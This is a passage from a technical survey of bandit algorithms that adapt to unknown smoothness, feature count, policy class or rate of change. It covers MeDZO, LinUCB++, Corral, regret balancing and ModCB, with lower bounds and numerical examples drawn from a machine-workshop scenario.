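1. Divide the dial into about B cells and run a standard bandit algorithm on them for about B rounds. Hadiji uses MOSS.
2. Keep a record of every dial position used in this phase.
3. Start afresh with half as many cells and twice as many rounds. Add the record of each earlier phase as one extra action. Taking that action means drawing a position at random from the record and using it again.
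4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the run ends.

With B = 1,000 and a million parts, the first phase uses about 1,000 cells for 1,000 parts. Each later phase has about half as many cells and twice as many parts, down to about 2 cells for 512,000 parts in the last phase. Hadiji's exact sizes are powers of two and somewhat larger.

Moving from fine to coarse grids is unusual. Other algorithms zoom in on promising cells and drop the rest. Which cells they can drop depends on how much higher the score could be elsewhere in a cell than at the positions already tried, which in turn depends on α and L. MeDZO avoids this decision. It starts with a grid fine enough for even quite rough functions, but uses it only briefly, because a long run with so many cells would add too much regret from learning which cells are best. As the phases get longer, the grid gets coarser so that the number of cells times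 the number of rounds stays at about B², which keeps this regret at about B per phase.

Eventually the cells become too wide to isolate the peak, so the algorithm also replays its past choices. Drawing at random from the actions recorded in a phase earns, on average, the same reward per step as that phase did. Each later phase therefore has at least one action that does about as well as the algorithm's average in its best earlier phase, however coarse the new grid is. The extra actions add little to the reward lost while learning because there is only one per earlier phase.

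Suppose α = 1 and L = 1. In the phase with 31 cells and 32,000 parts, the grid error and the loss from learning are each about 1,000 points, or roughly 0.03 per part. Every later grid has a larger error per part, which could reach 0.5 on the last grid, with two cells. By replaying its choices from the 31-cell phase, the algorithm keeps its loss to about 0.03 per part, or about 30,000 over a million parts, in line with the 31,600 in the table for m = 1/2. If the function were rougher, the grids would become too coarse sooner, and the algorithm would fall back on an earlier phase with a higher loss per part. It never has to identify the critical phase, because MOSS compares the scores of the available actions.

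A variant that restarts with longer and longer runs doesn't need to know T either. The proof of the main guarantee includes a factor of 412·(log₂ B)^(3/2), which is over 10,000 for the values of B used here. The guarantee is therefore weaker than the trivial bound of T at a million rounds, so the table shows only how regret scales.

In experiments, Hadiji compared MeDZO with CAB1 and with Locatelli and Carpentier's cell-discarding algorithm on three functions, in 75 runs of 300,000 rounds each. One function has a narrow spike next to a broad, slightly lower hump, much like the functions in the impossibility proof. The other two have many peaks. Hadiji ran the competing algorithms with a range of assumed smoothness exponents, and their regret depended heavily on the choice. The best exponent was unclear and seemed to differ between the two algorithms. MeDZO had reasonable regret on all three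 functions without being tuned for smoothness.

CAB1 also did surprisingly well when its assumed exponent was too high, although its results varied a lot between runs. It probably did well because coarse grids are quick to learn and the peaks in these functions are much wider than the spikes in the proof. Three functions can't test a worst-case guarantee, as Hadiji notes, and CAB1's result is a poor reason to assume high smoothness in general.

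Like MeDZO, the method in *Smooth Bandit Optimization* (Liu, Wang and Singh, 2020) reaches the frontier. It runs about log T copies of an algorithm, each assuming a different exponent, under a second algorithm that chooses among them. The designer picks the exponent at which regret should be optimal. If that exponent is 1, the regret for α = 1/2 is again of order T^(7/9), or about 46,400 for a million rounds.

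### Smoothness across contexts

Unknown smoothness also causes extra regret when there are only two actions, if the better one depends on the context. Suppose the workshop has two speeds and blanks of varying hardness. Each speed's average score is a function of hardness, and the operator must find the hardness at which the better speed changes. If the two functions are smooth, scores from blanks much harder or softer than that still help to locate it. If they are rough, the operator must try both speeds on many more blanks. Gur and colleagues give the example of Netflix choosing between two images for a film based on how much the viewer likes romances or comedies.

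An algorithm with the best possible regret rate for a smooth class of reward functions provably can't always have the best rate for a rougher class. In one example, the smoothness exponents are 0.15 and 0.075. The best regret for the rougher class is of order T^0.5, but an algorithm that is optimal for the smoother class must have regret of at least order T^0.618 on some rougher problem. Over a million rounds, that is about 5,100 instead of 1,000, ignoring constant factors. The theorem rules out adaptation for some pairs of exponents, but not all.

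Ma and Cai (2025), in *Nonparametric Bandits with Single-Index Rewards*, extended the impossibility result to problems with many features. In their model, each action's average reward depends on a single weighted sum of the features, and the agent knows neither the weights nor the shape of the curve relating the sum to the reward. Under some further conditions, for example that higher sums tend to go with higher rewards, regret grows with T at the same rate as if there were only one feature. Even then, the agent incurs extra regret if it doesn't know how smooth the reward function is.

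The main example compares smoothness exponents 1 and 2 when an algorithm chooses between two speeds using each part's measured hardness. The chance that the speeds' average scores differ by less than δ is roughly proportional to δ. An algorithm that is optimal for exponent 2 has regret of order T^(1/5), or about 16 points for a million parts. Suppose that, just to one side of the hardness at which the two speeds score equally, the speed that normally scores worse has a small bump in its scores, of height and width Δ, which makes it the better speed there. Detecting the bump means losing about 1/Δ points, so an algorithm that loses only 16 can miss a bump of about 0.06. It then loses about 0.06 points on about 6% of parts, or about 4,000 points in total. An algorithm designed for exponent 1 could have kept its regret to about 100 points.

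The size of this cost depends on how often the two actions are nearly equal. If near-ties are common enough, Ma and Cai's theorem no longer shows a cost of adaptation from exponent 1 to higher exponents. Ma and Cai, like Gur and colleagues, also show that an algorithm can adapt if the reward functions are self-similar, meaning that their roughness at fine scales can be inferred from their roughness at coarse ones.

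## When the number of features, the set of policies or the rate of change is unknown

The workshop may also not know how many of the machine's adjustments affect the score, how complex a rule it needs for matching speeds to blanks, or how often the best speed changes. Not knowing the number of relevant adjustments or the size of the policy set can multiply its worst-case regret many times over. Not knowing how often the best speed changes adds only logarithmic factors when scores are noisy and the changes don't respond to the agent's choices.

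### An unknown number of features

Suppose each way of running the machine combines a speed, a feed rate, a coolant flow and hundreds of smaller adjustments, and the average score is a weighted sum of these features. An engineer has ranked the features from most to least basic, and only the first d affect the score. Zhu and Nowak studied this problem for a fixed list of actions. An agent that knows d can run LinUCB, a version of UCB for linear rewards, on only the first d features, with regret of order √(dT).

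An agent that doesn't know d faces a trade-off. For any d up to B, if an algorithm's regret is at most B whenever no more than about d/2 features matter, then its regret is at least of order dT/B on some problem where d features matter. To see why, consider an ordinary bandit with d settings, where each setting has its own feature, equal to 1 for that setting and 0 for the others. The weights are then the settings' average scores. Keeping regret low when only the first feature matters amounts to favouring the first setting, and Lattimore's inequality gives dT/B for one favourite among d settings.

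Write d = T^α, and let θ(α) be the exponent of T in an algorithm's worst-case regret when at most T^α features matter. Zhu and Nowak's bound becomes

θ(α) ≥ min{max{θ(0), 1 + α − θ(0)}, 1}.

The designer chooses θ(0), the exponent for the easiest problems, anywhere from 1/2 to 1. With d known, the exponent would be (1 + α)/2. For a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, the best achievable regrets are:

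| Relevant features | d known | θ(0) = 1/2 | θ(0) = 5/8 | θ(0) = 3/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 5,600 | 31,600 |
| 32 | 5,600 | 31,600 | 5,600 | 31,600 |
| 1,000 | 31,600 | 1,000,000 | 178,000 | 31,600 |

An algorithm tuned for the easiest case risks a regret of 31,600 when the number of features that matter, d, is 32, compared with 5,600 if it were given d in advance. When d is 1,000, it has no useful regret guarantee. Each choice of θ(0) matches the rate achievable with known d at only one value of d. The proved lower bound includes a factor of 1/1,024, so the table shows how regret scales, not the regret of a particular run.

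Zhu and Nowak's algorithm, LinUCB++, reaches every point on this frontier up to logarithmic factors. It works much like MeDZO but uses features instead of cells. With θ(0) = 1/2 and a million rounds, it starts by running LinUCB on the first 2,048 features for 2,048 rounds, and its last phase uses eight features. A replay of an earlier phase has no features of its own, so LinUCB++ gives each earlier phase one artificial feature, which adds only about log T features in total.

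The analysis assumes that every action also exists in a stripped-down version without its less basic features, as when a manufacturer sells each product with and without the high-end extras. A more complicated variant does not need this assumption. The assumption failed in simulations with 2,500 rounds, 1,200 random actions and 600 features, 12 of which mattered, but LinUCB++ still had lower regret than every competitor except a version of LinUCB that was given the number of relevant features. However, results on random actions are weak evidence about the worst case. When the action lists satisfied the assumption and many features mattered, three other adaptive methods did worse than plain LinUCB with all the features. A designer who expects a complex problem may therefore do better to assume maximum complexity than to use a poor adaptive method.

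The engineer's ranking of the features also matters. Without it, any few of them might be the relevant ones, and regret of order √(dT) is unavoidable, where d is now the total number of features. With 400 features and a million rounds, √(dT) is 20,000, even if only 4 features matter.

Zhu found in *Interactive Machine Learning* (2023) that, when the features are ranked, the agent again loses little by having to adapt if it only has to identify the best action at the end.

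### An unknown policy class

If the workshop sorts its blanks into 72 grades of hardness and chooses among 4 speeds for each, there are 4^72 possible rules, a number whose natural logarithm is about 100. Exp4, a standard algorithm for contextual bandits, has regret of order √(KT·ln|Π|) against a class Π of |Π| policies, or about 20,000 over a million parts. The manager has one trusted rule and hopes for a regret of only about √(KT), or 2,000, if that rule is the best.

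Foster and colleagues posed their question about nested policy classes at the 2020 Conference on Learning Theory (COLT) and offered $300 for the first solution. They wanted a guarantee of order √(KT·ln|Πₘ|) against every class Πₘ at once, up to small extra terms. They would also have accepted a weaker guarantee of order T^α·(ln|Πₘ|)^(1−α), for some α from 1/2 up to but not including 1. Because the exponents add up to 1, regret would still grow more slowly than T for any class that an agent could learn if given only that class. Without that condition, the problem is easy to solve using Exp4 with suitable starting weights on the policies, which has regret of order √T·ln|Πₘ|. But over a million rounds, with ln|Πₘ| equal to 1,000, this regret equals the number of rounds, while an algorithm designed for that class alone would have regret of about 31,600, ignoring the number of actions.

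Teodor Marinov and Julian Zimmert showed in *The Pareto Frontier of model selection for general Contextual Bandits* that even the weaker guarantee is impossible. Apart from logarithmic factors and a factor for the number of classes, the best that an algorithm can guarantee against every class at once is

max{C, ln|Πₘ|/C}·√(KT),

where the designer chooses C. With C = 1, the workshop's regret is 2,000 against the trusted rule but 200,000 against the class of all rules. With C = 10 it is 20,000 against both. The agent then does as well against the large class as Exp4 would, but gains nothing when the trusted rule is best. An algorithm that runs one copy of Exp4 per class and learns which copy to follow achieves these guarantees.

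The proof uses a problem with three actions in which the agent gets almost full information. The scores of actions 1 and 2 always add up to 1, so trying either one reveals both scores. Action 3 has a fixed score slightly above 1/2 and reveals nothing. The trusted policy always takes action 3, and k other policies choose between actions 1 and 2 according to the context.

1. In the base world, all k policies average 1/2, which is Δ/4 below action 3. In each alternative world, one of them averages Δ/4 above action 3.
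2. Each trial of action 1 or 2 shows how all k policies would have done. Even so, finding out whether any of them is better takes about ln(k)/Δ² trials, as many as finding out which one.
3. Each trial loses about Δ in the base world. With a regret allowance of C√T, the agent can afford about C√T/Δ trials, which is too few if Δ is below about ln(k)/(C√T).
4. Missing an advantage of that size for T rounds loses about (ln(k)/C)·√T.

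With full feedback, ln(k) would appear only under a square root, but one safe action that reveals nothing is enough to remove the square root.

This argument covers only "proper" algorithms, such as Exp4, which choose a policy in each round before they see the context and then follow it. An improper algorithm could look at the context first and save its trials for the most informative rounds. Marinov and Zimmert could not extend the whole frontier to improper algorithms when contexts and rewards come from a fixed distribution, and *A second order regret bound for NormalHedge* (2026) still restates the bound with this restriction. However, no algorithm, proper or improper, can achieve even the weaker guarantee that Foster and colleagues asked for, whether or not the distribution is fixed. If the environment can react to the agent's past choices, the frontier also holds for all algorithms,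 up to a factor that depends on K.

### Checking rejected actions again

If the average score of each speed in the workshop stays fixed, a condition called stationarity, an agent that has shown a speed to be inferior never needs to try it again. But if the averages can change, a rejected speed may become the best while the scores of the speed in use stay the same. An agent without a guarantee that they are fixed must therefore keep retrying rejected speeds, and it loses reward each time it tries one that is still inferior.

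Auer, Chen and colleagues (2019) explain how to ration these checks in *Achieving Optimal Dynamic Regret for Non-stationary Bandits without Prior Information*. Small changes take the most trials to detect, but they also lose the least while undetected. A speed that was 0.2 points worse than the best needs checks only for changes larger than 0.2. The trials in each check should be consecutive instead of scattered over the run.

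*Tracking Most Significant Arm Switches in Bandits* (Suk and Kpotufe, 2021) presents META, an algorithm that uses such a schedule. In the sth round since its last restart, META begins a check of m rounds with probability 1/√(m·s), for a range of lengths m. Over a million rounds without a restart, this gives about 200 checks of 100 rounds, which can detect changes of about 0.1, and about 20 checks of 10,000 rounds, which can detect changes of about 0.01. Ignoring the number of speeds and logarithms, a check of m rounds loses about √m points, so the checks of either length lose about 2,000 points in total. There are only about log T different lengths, so all the checks together add about √T to the regret, apart from logarithmic factors.

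AdSwitch, introduced by Auer, Gajane and Ortner (2019) in *Adaptively Tracking the Best Bandit Arm*, was the first algorithm to match the known-change rate in this way. Regret here is measured against the best action in each round. If the averages stay fixed within each of S stretches of time, AdSwitch has regret of order √(KST), up to logarithms, without needing S as an input. For 10 speeds and a million parts, √(KST) is about 3,200 when nothing changes and 10,000 with ten stretches. AdSwitch also handles gradual drift, with regret at most of order √(KT) + (KV)^(1/3)·T^(2/3), where V is the total variation, the sum over all rounds of the largest change in any average. It doesn't need V as an input either.

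Counting every change overstates the difficulty. *A New Look at Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits* (2022) gives the example of an action whose average reward changes but which remains inferior. Suk and Kpotufe count a shift only when no safe action remains, meaning every action has lost at least √(Km) over some interval of m rounds since the previous shift. If another action becomes better by 0.05 for fewer than about 400 rounds, then falls back, the change doesn't count, because staying with the old action loses less than 20 points. META's regret is of order √(KT) times the square root of the number of stretches between such shifts, without advance knowledge of the shifts.

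### Changes that respond to the agent

All these guarantees assume an oblivious environment, one whose changes are fixed before the run begins, such as a machine that drifts with the seasons. They don't cover an adaptive adversary, such as a competitor who changes tactics after watching the agent.

Marinov and Zimmert proved that no algorithm can adapt to the number of switches against an adaptive adversary. If an algorithm's regret is at most C√(KT) against sequences of actions with at most one switch, it can be as high as (S/C)√(KT) against sequences with S switches. With 10 actions, 100 switches, a million rounds and C = 1, these figures are 3,200 and 316,000. Knowing that there are 100 switches would reduce the larger figure to 31,600. In their construction, one fallback action is always nearly as good as the best. The adversary changes which action is best as soon as the agent has made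 enough trials to find it, so the agent loses reward on every search and never gets to use what it found.

Qian and Wei (2026), in *Achieving Optimal Static and Dynamic Regret Simultaneously in Bandits with Deterministic Losses*, showed that this impossibility remains even without noise and with a known number of changes. They also explain why an oblivious environment is easier. Suppose a million rounds are split into blocks of 1,000. Action 1 always scores 1/2, and action 2 scores 1 during one stretch of L rounds per block and 0 otherwise. An agent that tries action 2 about once every 32 rounds, and stays with it for as long as it scores 1, has an expected regret against action 1 of at most about 32 − L/2 per block. If L is above about 63, the agent can expect to gain at least as many points from searching for the good stretch as it loses. If L is smaller, an agent that never searches misses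 at most about 32 points per block. An adaptive adversary can end the stretch as soon as the agent finds it, so the agent never recovers the points it lost by searching.

*Toward Optimal Switching Regret for Multi-Armed Bandits with Oblivious Adversary* (Mengxiao Zhang, 2026) settles the oblivious case. Its algorithm has regret of order √((S+1)KT)·log⁴ T against the best sequence with S switches, for every S at once, even if scores vary arbitrarily from round to round. The algorithm starts with a slow learner suited to few switches. On a random half of the rounds, it shifts a little probability towards other actions, over time intervals of many lengths, and records how much this improves the score. Once the recorded improvement is large enough to offset the extra regret of a faster learner, the algorithm restarts with twice the learning rate. For a million rounds log⁴ T is about 36,000, so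 the bound is too loose to be useful at that length, but it does show that the obstacle for adaptive adversaries does not arise with oblivious ones. The sets of action sequences with at most S switches are nested policy classes, so the general answer to the COLT problem is too pessimistic in this case too.

### What checking costs when nothing changes

The positive results allow regret of order √(KT) even if no average ever changes. In *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits*, Xiaojin Zhang (2026) examines what happens when an agent aims for less regret than that. Suppose there is no noise, the current speed scores 0.5, and ten other speeds score 0.4. At some point, one of the ten may rise to 0.6. The agent knows all of this except whether the rise will happen, when it will happen, and which speed will improve.

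Let r be the regret that the agent may incur if nothing changes, n the number of other speeds (10 here), and g the size of the gap (0.1). The lowest possible worst-case regret if one speed improves is, up to constant factors,

min{gT, g√(nT) + g²nT/(r + gn)}.

The last term comes from counting checks. Each check loses g, so with r = 100 the agent can make 1,000 checks, or 100 per speed. Over a million rounds, it checks each speed about once every 10,000 rounds. An improvement can go unnoticed for about that long, at a loss of 0.1 points per round, or 1,000 points in total.

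| Regret allowed if nothing changes | Regret if one speed improves |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 9,400 |
| 100 | 1,300 |
| 316 | 630 |
| 1,000 | 420 |

Beyond about 316 points, a larger allowance hardly helps. Even with its constant, which is 1/8 for the last term, the lower bound implies that an agent that allows itself only 10 points when nothing changes must risk at least 1,100 points if one speed improves. The same trade-off holds, up to constants, when the improvement is temporary.

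This trade-off has long been known for noisy problems. *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (2008) includes a lower bound showing that the less a policy explores, the longer it may keep using an inferior action after a change. UCB's regret grows only with log T when nothing changes and the gaps between actions stay fixed. An agent must give up that slow growth to achieve regret of order √T after a change.

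Xiaojin Zhang also compares an agent that knows nothing about the amount of change with one that knows an upper bound V on the total variation. Without noise, the informed agent's best possible regret is of order K + √(KT)·min{V, √V}, up to a maximum of T. If V = 0, this is K, because one trial of each speed shows which is permanently best. On some problem, an uninformed agent's regret must exceed the informed agent's by a factor of order (T/K)^(1/4). For fixed g, the trade-off requires the product of the regret when nothing changes and the regret after an improvement to be at least of order KT. The informed agent's two regrets are of order K and √(KT), so their product is too small by a factor of √(T/K). Splitting this factor equally between the two regrets means each must be larger by (T/K)^(1/4), which is about 17 for 11 speeds and a million parts. However, the constant in the proof is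 1/128, so the proved factor exceeds 1 only when T/K is above about 270 million.

This is consistent with AdSwitch and META losing only logarithmic factors by not knowing how much changes, because the benchmark is different. With noisy scores, even an agent that knows that nothing will change has a worst-case regret of order √(KT), about 3,300 for 11 speeds, because it has to tell similar speeds apart. Checking for change adds about the same amount again, which hardly affects the rate. Without noise, the same agent would lose only about 11 points, and checking would account for nearly all of the 3,300. META's guarantee also covers noise-free scores, but it still contains the √(KT) term.

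A bound on the total variation reduces exploration so much because it lets the agent reject speeds permanently. After one noise-free trial of each speed, any speed that scores more than 2V below the best can never become the best. With V = 0.05, the agent can drop every speed that scores more than 0.1 below the best. If the designer has underestimated the total variation and a dropped speed later rises by 0.3, the agent will not detect the change because it no longer tries that speed.

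## Algorithms that choose the complexity level while learning, and when this is cheap

Suppose the workshop has two programs for setting up its milling machine, one that assumes 4 features affect the score and one that assumes 400 do. The workshop can run both under a master, an algorithm that chooses which program sets up the machine for each part, so it doesn't have to pick one in advance. A master works with many kinds of learner, whereas MeDZO and LinUCB++ each handle a single kind of complexity. The lower bounds for dimension and policy classes still apply to a master, but two designs come close to them, and under some conditions an agent loses little by not knowing the complexity.

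### Why a neglected learner falls behind

With full feedback, every learner can update on all the feedback, whichever learner the master follows. Under bandit feedback, a learner gets useful data only when the master uses that learner's choice.

A standard bandit algorithm that treats each learner as one setting fails as the master, as Agarwal, Luo and colleagues (2016) explain in *Corralling a Band of Bandit Algorithms*. A setting has a fixed average score, but a learner improves with practice. The 400-feature learner spends its early rounds on unpromising combinations and scores badly, so the master switches to the other learner, and the 400-feature learner never gets the data it needs to improve. The master may still do nearly as well as the 400-feature learner did during the run, but much worse than that learner would have done alone.

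Agarwal and colleagues construct a pair of learners in which one, running alone, has regret that doesn't grow with T, while any master that combines the two has regret proportional to T. A guarantee for a master therefore needs some assumption about how learners perform when the master selects them in only some rounds.

### Corral and Hedged-FTRL

Corral, the master that Agarwal and colleagues propose, works with losses instead of rewards:

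1. In each round, draw a learner at random, with probability pᵢ for learner i, and use its choice.
2. Divide the resulting loss by pᵢ and pass it to that learner. Give the other learners a loss of zero.
3. Lower the probability of learners with high accumulated losses.
4. Whenever a learner's probability falls below a threshold, lower the threshold and raise the master's learning rate for that learner, so that its probability recovers quickly if it starts to do well.

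The division in step 2 makes each learner's feedback correct on average, but a learner chosen with probability 1/100 receives a zero in about 99 rounds out of 100 and a loss 100 times its true size in the other. Corral requires learners to be stable, meaning that such feedback increases their regret by at most a factor of (1/p)^α, where p is the learner's lowest probability during the run. For Exp4, α is 1/2, so a lowest probability of 1/100 can multiply its regret by up to ten.

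The master algorithm's probability p of choosing a learner must not fall too fast. Under Exp3, a standard bandit algorithm, p can shrink exponentially as losses accumulate. Earlier masters prevented this by trying every learner at a fixed minimum rate, which raised regret from order √T to T^(2/3). Corral instead weights learners so that 1/p grows only linearly with accumulated loss.

Step 4 compensates for the remaining harm. Let R be the regret of learner i when it runs alone, η the master's initial learning rate, M the number of learners, and ρ roughly the inverse of the learner's lowest probability. For α = 1/2, and up to constants and logarithms, the master's regret is at most

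M/η + ηT − ρ/η + √ρ·R.

The first two terms are the ordinary regret from choosing among M options. The last term is the regret added when the master rarely picks the learner, and the negative term comes from raising the learning rate. Together, the last two terms never exceed ηR²/4, however low the learner's probability falls. For a learner with R = √(dT) and a master with η = 1/(C√T), this limit is d√T/(4C), so the full bound is roughly max{C, d/C}·√T, ignoring the number of learners.

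This is the same trade-off as on the Pareto frontier for policy classes, with the number of features d replacing ln|Πₘ|. A master tuned to match the 4-feature learner's regret of about 2,000 over a million parts can have a regret of about 200,000 if 400 features matter, ten times that of the 400-feature learner alone. Corral can match the right learner's regret to within a factor of about M, but only if the designer sets η using that regret.

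Hedged-FTRL, from *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits* (2021), replaces the separate learning rates with an explicit credit for each learner. Whenever a learner's probability reaches a new low, the master subtracts enough from that learner's accumulated loss to bring its total credit to √ρ·R, the most that being chosen rarely can have added to its regret. *The Pareto Frontier of model selection for general Contextual Bandits* reaches the frontier by running this master over copies of Exp4. The guarantee holds even against an adaptive adversary, and the learners need not have nested policy classes or the same actions.

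Many learners cannot handle losses divided by small probabilities. UCB's confidence intervals, for instance, assume rewards in a fixed range. *Model Selection in Contextual Stochastic Bandit Problems* (Pacchiano, Rao and colleagues, 2020) instead gives learners the original rewards and wraps each learner in a smoothing procedure. When the master selects a learner, it plays one new policy and then one drawn at random from its past policies, much as MeDZO replays earlier phases. This keeps the learner's expected loss per round from rising while it waits for more data.

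They also prove that a master's regret can be of order √T even if the best learner's regret grows only with log T. For example, if two learners each use a different fixed speed, the better one has no regret, but the master still has to solve an ordinary two-armed bandit problem to find out which speed is better.

### Regret balancing

The second design chooses learners by their promised regret instead of at random. The designer gives each learner this promised regret, a bound on what it should lose in its first n rounds if its assumptions hold. *Regret Bound Balancing and Elimination for Model Selection in Bandits and RL* (Pacchiano, Dann and colleagues, 2020) always runs the learner whose promised regret so far is lowest, which keeps the promised regrets roughly equal.

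Suppose the regret bounds after n rounds are 2√n for the 4-feature learner and 20√n for the 400-feature one. The master keeps the two bounds equal by giving the first learner 100 times as many rounds as the second. After a million parts, the first has had about 990,000 rounds and the second about 9,900, and each has a regret bound of about 2,000. If both bounds hold, the master loses at most about 4,000 points, twice the bound for the 4-feature learner alone.

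The master also tests the promises. After 990,000 parts, the first learner's promise implies that its average is within 0.002 of the best possible. If it averages 0.60 while the other learner averages 0.70, the promise must be false, and the master permanently drops the first learner. The test allows for chance variation in both averages, so with high probability the master never drops a learner whose promise holds.

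The test can miss a smaller shortfall. The 400-feature learner has had only 9,900 parts, and its promise allows an average up to 0.2 below the best possible while it is still learning. If the first learner is also 0.2 below the best, the test can't distinguish the two, and the master can lose about 200,000 points over the run. The right learner alone would have lost at most 20,000. For promises of the form c√n with c at least 1, the bound is (M + c√B)·c√T, where c is the right learner's constant and B is the number of learners that break their promises. This again leaves an extra factor of c.

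The extra factor disappears in long runs if wrong learners are clearly wrong. Suppose the 4-feature learner loses 0.5 points on every part. Ignoring the allowance for chance, the master drops it after about 160,000 parts, so it loses about 80,000 points in total, however long the run is. Over 100 million parts, the right learner's promised regret is 200,000, and the wrong learner adds about 40% to that. *Corralling Stochastic Bandit Algorithms* (2020) makes a similar assumption, that the best setting available to one learner beats every other learner's best setting by a clear gap.

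Promises based on theory are usually far too loose, which weakens the test. *Data-Driven Online Model Selection With Regret Guarantees* (Pacchiano, Dann and Gentile, 2023) presents two algorithms in which the master estimates them during the run. The first, D³RB, starts every learner with a low value of c. When a learner fails the test, the master doubles that learner's c instead of dropping the learner. The second, ED²RB, estimates c directly from the gap between the learner's average and the highest average. Both have regret of at most order cM√T + c²√(MT), where c now reflects the best learner's performance in this run rather than its theoretical promise.

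Using actual performance helps because the same learner's results can vary widely between runs. A version of UCB that explores too little either finds the best setting quickly or gets stuck on a worse one. A master with several copies can use one that is doing well more often. In a synthetic experiment with identical copies, D³RB had an average regret of 431, against 5,498 for Corral. In another experiment, 5 of 15 features mattered and each learner assumed a different number of relevant features. Regret was 1,556 for ED²RB, 3,166 for Corral, and 4,223 for a balancing algorithm with a grid of fixed regret bounds. Either D³RB or ED²RB had the lowest regret in five of six experiments, each with 100 runs. The exception was a simple five-armed bandit, for which plain UCB was the best master.

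### Tests on reinforcement learning agents

In *Improved Training Mechanism for Reinforcement Learning via Online Model Selection* (December 2025), Afshar and Pacchiano tested six masters on PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO's performance depends on its step size, which controls how far each update changes the policy. Each master chose among five copies of PPO, with step sizes from 0.01 down to 0.000001, on three control tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo.

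D³RB and ED²RB did best, ahead of Corral, UCB, Exp3 and balancing with fixed promises. UCB led at first but then stopped improving, because it kept using a step size that was best only early in training. Here, treating learners as fixed settings led to the opposite error, in which the master stayed too long with a learner that started well. Each result averages only three runs, too few to establish small differences between masters.

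In a second set of tests, D³RB chose among three neural networks for DQN, another standard algorithm, on four Atari games, and much of the training went to the weaker networks. The best network got 58% of the training episodes on Pong but only 41% on Ms. Pac-Man, where the second-best got 40%. The third network failed on almost every game when it trained alone, yet it still got between 19% and 28% of the episodes. Balancing makes some of this waste unavoidable, because D³RB gives each learner a share of episodes proportional to 1/c². A learner with twice the best learner's c still gets a quarter as many episodes.

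The c² term in D³RB's bound disappears in a method that Afshar, Zhang and Pacchiano (2026), in *Bayesian Online Model Selection*, published in February 2026. It starts from a prior, a probability distribution over possible environments. After trying each learner once, it repeats the following steps:

1. Draw a set of average rewards for the actions from the current beliefs.
2. Work out how much each learner's past choices would have lost if those averages were correct.
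3. Run the learner with the smallest total loss, then update the beliefs with the result.

The beliefs are based on data from all the learners, so each trial helps evaluate every learner. The regret, averaged over the prior, is at most of order c*M√T + √(MT), where c* is the largest value that the best learner's coefficient takes in any environment.

This definition makes the bound less useful for nested classes. If some environments in the prior need 4 features and others need 400, c* is 20, and the regret bound with two learners is about 40,000 for a million parts. Always running the 400-feature learner would keep regret to about 20,000 in every environment. The bound is more useful when no single learner does well everywhere. It also assumes that the prior is correct. In Afshar and colleagues' experiments, however, including at least one learner with sound assumptions helped the master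 recover from a wrong prior.

### Features that vary enough

In a contextual bandit, a random trial can give information about many features at once if each blank arrives with different measurements. A fixed list of actions lacks this advantage. Foster and colleagues use it to test whether a simple linear model is adequate without first learning the complex one.

The algorithm ModCB starts with the smallest set of features and runs a version of Exp4 on it. On a small, shrinking share of rounds, it picks an action at random and uses the results to check whether a larger set would predict scores better. If so, it moves to the larger set.

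Learning the weights of 400 extra features takes on the order of 400 trials, but detecting whether the features matter takes on the order of √400, or 20. Let x be the list of extra features in a trial, rescaled and with anything the basic features already explain removed, and let y be the score. If the extra features matter, the average of y·x is not zero. ModCB estimates the squared length of this average, which is faster than estimating every entry. For each pair of trials s and t, it computes yₛyₜ(xₛ·xₜ), whose expected value is that squared length. Averaging over all pairs from n trials gives an error of only about √d/n, where d is the number of extra features, because the noise in the separate features largely cancels out.

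This works only if the features vary enough. For any weights whose squares sum to 1, the weighted sum of the features must have an average square of at least γ² under random actions. Otherwise, a feature could matter for the best action but rarely appear in random trials. The regret bounds contain powers of 1/γ. The lower bound for unknown dimension uses an example in which each of d settings has its own feature, so γ² is 1/d. With 100 settings, a factor of 1/γ³ is 1,000, which makes ModCB's guarantee useless there, so it doesn't conflict with the lower bound.

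ModCB has two tunings, with regret of order T^(2/3)·d^(1/3) and T^(3/4) + √(dT). For finite sets of actions, the wrapped version of Corral from Pacchiano, Rao and colleagues has regret of order d√T and needs no condition on γ. For a million rounds, ignoring constants, γ and the number of actions, they compare as follows:

| Relevant features | d known | Corral | ModCB, first tuning | ModCB, second tuning |
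|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 15,900 | 33,600 |
| 400 | 20,000 | 400,000 | 73,700 | 51,600 |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | no useful bound | 215,000 | 132,000 |

Adaptation adds relatively little regret only when many features matter. With 4 features, ModCB's forced random trials add far more regret than learning the weights does. But its regret grows more slowly than T whenever an algorithm given the number of relevant features, d, could achieve this. No algorithm can guarantee the same for general policy classes. In a simulation with 1,000 features, 10 of which mattered, ModCB beat LinUCB run on all 1,000. On average, it also beat an algorithm that was told the number was 10, because it sometimes kept using fewer than 10 features and learned a nearly optimal policy sooner.

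Under a stronger condition, that every nonzero weight is well away from zero, the extra regret does not grow with T. *The Pareto Frontier of model selection for general Contextual Bandits* cites an algorithm with regret of order √(dT) plus a term that depends on the smallest nonzero weight but not on T. The algorithm can detect the nonzero weights after a fixed number of trials, but that number can be enormous. With 400 features in total and a smallest nonzero weight of 0.1, the extra term is about 7 billion.

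### Rewards that are equally rough at every scale

For unknown smoothness, the corresponding condition is self-similarity. Suppose the operator estimates how a speed's average score depends on hardness by grouping blanks into bands. Halving the width of the bands halves the largest error if the smoothness exponent is 1, but reduces it by only about 30% if the exponent is 1/2. Ordinary smoothness assumptions limit the error to at most a certain size, and self-similarity adds that, at every scale, the error is also at least about that size somewhere.

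The agent can then estimate the exponent from fairly wide bands, which require few parts. Gur and colleagues do this with a version of Lepski's method, which compares estimates at successively finer scales. Their algorithm passes the estimated exponent to a standard contextual bandit algorithm. Its regret is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible when the exponent is known.

Self-similarity helps only by letting the learner estimate the exponent from data. It rules out functions such as the one used to prove the lower bound, which has a single narrow bump. When the exponent is already known, the minimax rate is the same with or without self-similarity.

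### When only the final choice counts

An agent loses little by having to choose between learners if only its final choice counts, as with unknown smoothness, ranked features and the share of optimal settings. The goal is then low simple regret, which is how far the average score of that choice falls below the best.

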